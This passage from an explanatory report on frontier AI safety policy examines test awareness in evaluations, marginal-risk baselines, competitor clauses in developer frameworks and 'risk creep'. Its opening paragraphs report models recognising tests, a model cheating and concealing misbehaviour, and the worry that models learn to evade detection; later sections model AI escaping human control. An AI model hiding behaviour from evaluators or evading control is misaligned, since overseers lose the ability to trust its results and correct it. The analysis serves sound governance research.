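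If both models recognised a quarter of the tests, their scores would be equal and the comparison would give the right answer. Test awareness therefore cancels out only when it affects both models equally. A developer comparing a new model with its predecessor can't assume this if larger size and later training make models more aware. It also can't easily correct for the difference by counting the model's remarks about tests. Heidari and colleagues found that what models wrote about being tested had little connection with the signs of awareness they detected inside the models.

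There is less evidence that awareness changes behaviour much. Kaplan found that behaviour changed no more or less on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. When he put 100 examples of harmful advice in the model's prompt, it mentioned tests on 75% of questions, its highest rate, but its behaviour barely changed. He also cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But Kaplan didn't study models that hide their behaviour on purpose, and he accepts that such a model could defeat any behavioural test it recognised.

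A model's suspicion that it is being tested also does less harm if the same thing triggers it in real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work by the UK's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a strange request makes a model suspect a test, and real users make equally strange requests, the model will be suspicious in both settings, and the test still represents real use. A fake company network that no real customer would have is a bigger problem, because it raises suspicion only in the test. Testers can look for such differences by showing a model records from both settings and asking it which is more likely to come from a test.

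If testers can't rule out deliberate concealment, a falling rate of bad behaviour may mean that models behave better or that they hide more. GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly overt in cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, because it suggested that the company would also catch worse tendencies. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far less such behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a standard test before release can't settle which explanation is right, and that outside testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

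## Whether a rival's model or an earlier model may be the baseline

Developers often estimate a new model's marginal risk, the amount it adds to a baseline, because nobody can directly measure the chance of a rare disaster. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, but the result depends heavily on the baseline.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack would be 1% if attackers had only the tools of 2021. Now that several companies sell capable models, the chance is 4%, and one more model on sale would raise it to 4.2%. The new model's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points compared with 2021 but 0.2 points compared with today. A company that limits marginal risk to 1 point would therefore withhold the model under the first comparison and release it under the second.

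Both figures can be misleading. The 3.2 points include 3 points of risk that other companies' models would cause anyway, and we can't tell from the 0.2 points whether 4% was already too high.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga define a "pre-AI" baseline as a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Companies can use both. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's policy in 2025 used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model was before safeguards, but let the company consider its rivals when deciding which safeguards to require.

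Williams and colleagues found that six of thirteen organisations with published frameworks refer to rivals' models in their policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft, for example, considers what a model adds to the tools already available, including models that anyone can download.

### Clauses about weaker rivals

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would have consulted governments before loosening its restrictions.

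Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024 and kept the wider wording in version 2.2, from May 2025. The exception applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because the extra risk attributable to it "would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to reduce that risk.

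Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made a larger change. Anthropic no longer promises to bring the absolute risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers do. It lists the measures it expects to carry out in any case and, separately, recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a promise to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

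Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, sets extra conditions for cases where the company judges that the industry's absolute risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low. Anthropic must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits justify continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument about marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

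OpenAI added its clause to the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company can adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must judge that the change would "not meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. The clause doesn't specify whether OpenAI has to restore its safeguards if the other developer later improves its safeguards.

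OpenAI's internal safety advisers also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models in ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't apply the clause's conditions to these decisions.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The clause may change, because OpenAI has begun to rewrite the framework.

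### The case for matching a rival

If a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download and that has no protection against misuse, a competent attacker refused by your model can use the rival's instead. Your filters still cost money and turn away some biologists with legitimate questions. If they no longer prevent any attacks, it is hard to say what purpose they serve. Under a pre-AI baseline, your model would still be held responsible for help that attackers could get elsewhere.

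In its September 2025 framework, quoted by Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind similarly says that some security protections are effective only if all the relevant organisations adopt them. One company's strong security does much less for society if thieves can take an equally capable model from a company with weak security.

Anthropic also makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on attackers switching models. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem because the best result requires everyone to act together. The company said in February 2026 that the situation had not yet arisen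 but looked likely enough to prepare for.

OpenAI made a related complaint in December 2026, after suspending training of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposed common standards so that companies would no longer be at a disadvantage for taking more precautions.

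A rule that ignored these reasons could do harm. If strict limits drove every careful company out of the market, only careless ones would remain. The European Union's code of practice seems to accept part of the reasoning. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing developers to compare their security risks with those of openly available models, but find it less clear whether developers may do the same for safety risks. Treating the two differently makes some sense. A thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than a free one, but a company that makes its model less safe may still harm its own users.

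### What the developer would have to know

A developer that wants to relax its safeguards for this reason has to show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit, doubt that companies can do this reliably. If a developer is 80% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, it can be only about 51% sure that all three are true.

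Judging capability is difficult even when a company has full access to the model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards although it hadn't yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company knows less about a rival's model, and the rival's announcements may exaggerate what it can do. A shared measure might help. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed one based on how well a model predicts the next part of a text, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

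Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret, and a model's answers may not reveal those the developer applied before release. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. The more dangerous mistakes are overestimating a rival's capability and underestimating its safeguards, because either may lead a company to relax its own safeguards without good reason. Competition gives companies a motive to make these mistakes.

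Even with perfect information about the rival, whether the total risk stays level depends on how attackers behave. According to Williams and colleagues, for the risk to stay level, attackers would have to know that the weaker model exists and could help them, and be able to switch to it with little trouble. The researchers consider both conditions questionable. Running a downloadable model may require powerful computers and technical skill that using a company's website does not.

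Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, and all of them can already use a famous company's well-protected model. Seventy of them know about a rival's unprotected model, and 56 of those have the skill and equipment to run it. If the famous company drops its safeguards to match the rival, the number of people who can use an unprotected model rises from 56 to 100. The company has added a lot of risk, even though its model is no more dangerous than one already available.

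The remaining condition is that attackers gain nothing from using two models together, which the researchers think is unlikely. One model may be better at chemistry and another at writing software to control laboratory equipment. An attacker with unrestricted use of both might then succeed when neither model alone would be enough. In that case, the second unprotected model adds risk even if every attacker already has the first.

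### Accidents and loss of control

The argument about switching applies only to people who are looking for a harmful model. A user who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for it and wouldn't have gone to a rival for it. Harms of this kind, including damage to mental health, increase with the number of people who use poorly protected models.

Suppose that weak safeguards lead to one serious accident per million users and strong ones to one per ten million. A rival with weak safeguards has 10 million users, and a larger company with strong safeguards has 100 million. Each can expect ten accidents, for a total of 20. If the larger company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, it can expect 100 accidents, and the total rises to 110. The larger company could then defend its decision by pointing out that its accident rate is no higher than the rival's, even though the decision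 led to 90 more accidents.

Loss of control is a clearer case, because attackers play no part in it. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and another has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199,

or about 2%. The first model's risk doesn't make room for the second's. In the earlier cutoff formula, s would be zero here, because releasing the second model does nothing to make the first one safer. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which could make the combination worse than either alone. On the other hand, companies use similar methods, so the risks may not be independent. If a shared flaw would cause both models to escape or neither, a second model hardly changes the chance that at least one escapes.

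Marginal risk can also look smallest when the total is largest. Suppose each developer's model has an independent chance of 50% of causing a global catastrophe. That figure is far too high for anyone to accept, but it makes the effect easy to see:

| Developers already going ahead | Total risk before | Added by one more | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
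| 3 | 87.5% | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

A limit of 2 percentage points on marginal risk would stop the first developer but allow the sixth to go ahead, though their models are equally dangerous. The sixth developer is correct that it adds less than 2 points, since a catastrophe is almost certain whatever it does. But once all six are going ahead, each can make the same calculation, and together they have created a risk of 98.4%.

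Courts have faced the same reasoning. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without the exposure at its mine. Some courts would still hold every operator liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness that all of them helped to cause. The researchers think an AI company might face similar liability, especially if it had recognised a danger, installed safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had none.

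Other industries rarely accept a competitor's failings as a defence. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut maintenance because another airline had killed more passengers. The researchers find that the argument is occasionally used in biology, where another laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, which limits how far any of them can lower its standards.

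### Small steps that add up

A developer's own earlier model may seem a safer baseline than a rival's, since the developer can test both. But a rule that allows each model to be slightly worse than the last can permit a large change over time. Suppose each release may carry up to 10% more risk than the one before. If the first model's risk is r, the permitted risk after n further releases is

r × 1.1ⁿ.

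The permitted risk nearly doubles after seven releases, reaches about 3.1 times the starting level after 12, and is almost ten times that level after 24, even though every release complies with the rule.

Risk can rise faster when rivals' models are the baseline. If four companies each release three models a year, and each new model may be 10% riskier than the newest one on sale, twelve increases can happen in one year, whereas one company alone would take four. A developer can also split a large increase into smaller ones. A model with 21% more risk than the last would break the rule, but two releases that each add 10% would reach the same total without breaking it.

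The Frontier Model Forum describes "risk creep", in which each model adds too little risk to cross a threshold based on added risk, while the total risk grows. The Forum also warns that one irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. Chen and Alaga similarly conclude that, with post-AI baselines, each model may appear safe as an increment while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to state which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the combined risk before then.

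Williams and colleagues distinguish this slow accumulation from a "race to the bottom", in which one company drops its safeguards and several others quickly follow. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits how far it can lower its own safeguards in such a race, but that limit depends on how careful the least careful company is. Slow drift may be harder to stop, because no single release gives the public or a regulator an obvious reason to object.

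A rule that each new model be "no worse than the last model", even with no margin, can let a large decline build up over many models. Tests can miss small changes, especially when failures are rare, so each model can pass while being slightly worse than the one before. The developer could detect the total decline by comparing the newest model directly with the first, if it can still run the first.

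### Railways, drugs and medical devices

Regulators in other fields have used existing products as baselines for decades, and their rules differ in ways that matter for AI. European transport regulation includes a French principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). Williams and colleagues quote a definition under which a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art". The rule doesn't allow even a slight decline. Its baseline is also the state of the art rather than a careless competitor, so the standard for new systems rises as the best existing ones improve.

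A new railway system often replaces an old one and carries many of the same passengers, but a new AI model may go on sale alongside its predecessor and attract additional users. The number of accidents can then rise even if the new model is exactly as dangerous as the old one. A rule based on the predecessor therefore holds the risk per user steady, but not necessarily the total risk.

If the rule includes a margin, small declines can add up, as they can in drug trials. Once an effective treatment exists, it may be unethical to give patients a dummy pill, so researchers can instead test whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by no more than a set amount. Suppose the first drug cures 80% of patients, half of all patients would recover without treatment, and each new drug may cure up to 5 percentage points fewer than the last. The second drug could cure 75% and the third 70%. The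 seventh could cure 50%, the same as no treatment, even though every drug passed its trial. Statisticians call this "biocreep". Comparing every new drug with the first one, or with the best one so far, would prevent it.

In the United States, manufacturers can bring many medical devices to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. That device may have reached the market the same way, and a chain of such comparisons can lead back to a product that nobody tested to modern standards. Small differences can add up along the chain until the latest device differs greatly from the first. If the first device was unsafe, similarity to it doesn't show that a later one is safe.

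AI companies also save work by relying on earlier decisions. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model derived from one it has already found to be below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for one small adjustment, but over a long series of them it matters whether the company compares the latest version with the model it originally assessed or with the previous version.

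Anthropic avoids this ambiguity with a rule that it must publish a new analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The baseline therefore changes only when Anthropic publishes a new analysis. Suppose it has analysed model A, and then releases B and C, each slightly more capable than the last. B may not require a new analysis, but C does if it is significantly more capable than A, even if it is only slightly more capable than B.

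### Using the best model so far

Defenders of comparative standards can point out that drift depends on the choice of baseline. A developer could compare each model with the best one so far, instead of the previous one. The following invented figures show how the cutoffs differ if a model's deception rate may be at most 10% higher than the baseline's:

| Model | Deception rate | Cutoff based on the first model | Cutoff based on the previous model | Cutoff based on the best so far |
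|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 6.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 11.0% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 11.0% | 7.9% | 6.6% |

If the baseline is the first model, every model passes, so the developer could lose everything it gained with model 2. Every model also passes if the baseline is its predecessor, even though the rate rises with every release after the second. If the baseline is the best model so far, models 4 and 5 fail. Each improvement then permanently tightens the standard, and later models may exceed the best rate by no more than 10%.

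Some of Anthropic's safety commitments depend on how it compares with its competitors. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that the model is safe, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay its own models until it can. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. It has also promised to delay if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable AI and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

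None of these promises to delay covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the situation that most worries critics of competitor clauses. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, but the company would make that decision at the time.

Comparing with the best model has drawbacks too. By chance, some models will look better than they are. If ten models each deceive at a true rate of 10%, and testers give each a separate set of 1,000 items, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 8.5%. If the threshold allows a rate 10% higher than that, the cutoff is about 9.4%, so an eleventh model with the same true rate would probably fail. The lowest rate may also belong to a model that avoids deceiving people by refusing to answer most questions. The developer then has to decide whether such a model is really the best, which again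 requires deciding what makes an alternative appropriate.

The best model from a company, or from the whole industry, may still be poor. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards as stringent as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information to make that possible. Standards would tend to rise if this baseline means the strongest current practice, but if it means typical practice, a general decline would lower the standard for everybody.

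### How fixed baselines and fixed limits change

A baseline tied to 2021 or 2023 stops this kind of drift, because later models don't alter it. Twelve releases that may each be up to 10% riskier than the 2023 baseline can all reach 1.1 times its risk, but none can reach 3.1 times. (Their combined risk may still grow as more of them go on sale.)

Measuring how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021 gets harder over time. Testers need a group who work with only those tools, but they can't remove what people have already learned from using AI models. The comparison also becomes less informative once every leading model is far more helpful than the old tools. It shows that all these models need safeguards, but not which safeguards are enough. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies may be unable to keep a fixed standard if their competitors don't share it.

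Supporters of comparison can also reply that a company can rewrite a fixed limit whenever it becomes inconvenient. xAI removed both of its numerical limits in less than a year. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. In October 2024, it replaced a threshold for AI that could copy itself and operate independently with a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first described, didn't justify those safeguards.

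In May 2025, Anthropic expanded the kinds of insiders that one of its security standards doesn't have to protect against. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's protections, so the few employees able to steal a model didn't affect the risk much. That may be right, but a company that writes its own limit can always find such reasons, good or bad, when a model is nearly ready.

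A fixed limit is only as firm as the procedure for changing it. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, and the company must publish the new version and record what changed, so outsiders can compare the two versions and ask for reasons. A standard that refers to the newest model on sale, however, can weaken as soon as a rival releases something more dangerous, even if the company doesn't change the text. OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment and Anthropic's duty to get approval from its board and trust make some of these changes visible. But people learn from an announcement only that a company has relaxed its safeguards. To judge whether the total risk has stayed level, they would also need evidence about the rival's model, which the rival may have no reason to provide.
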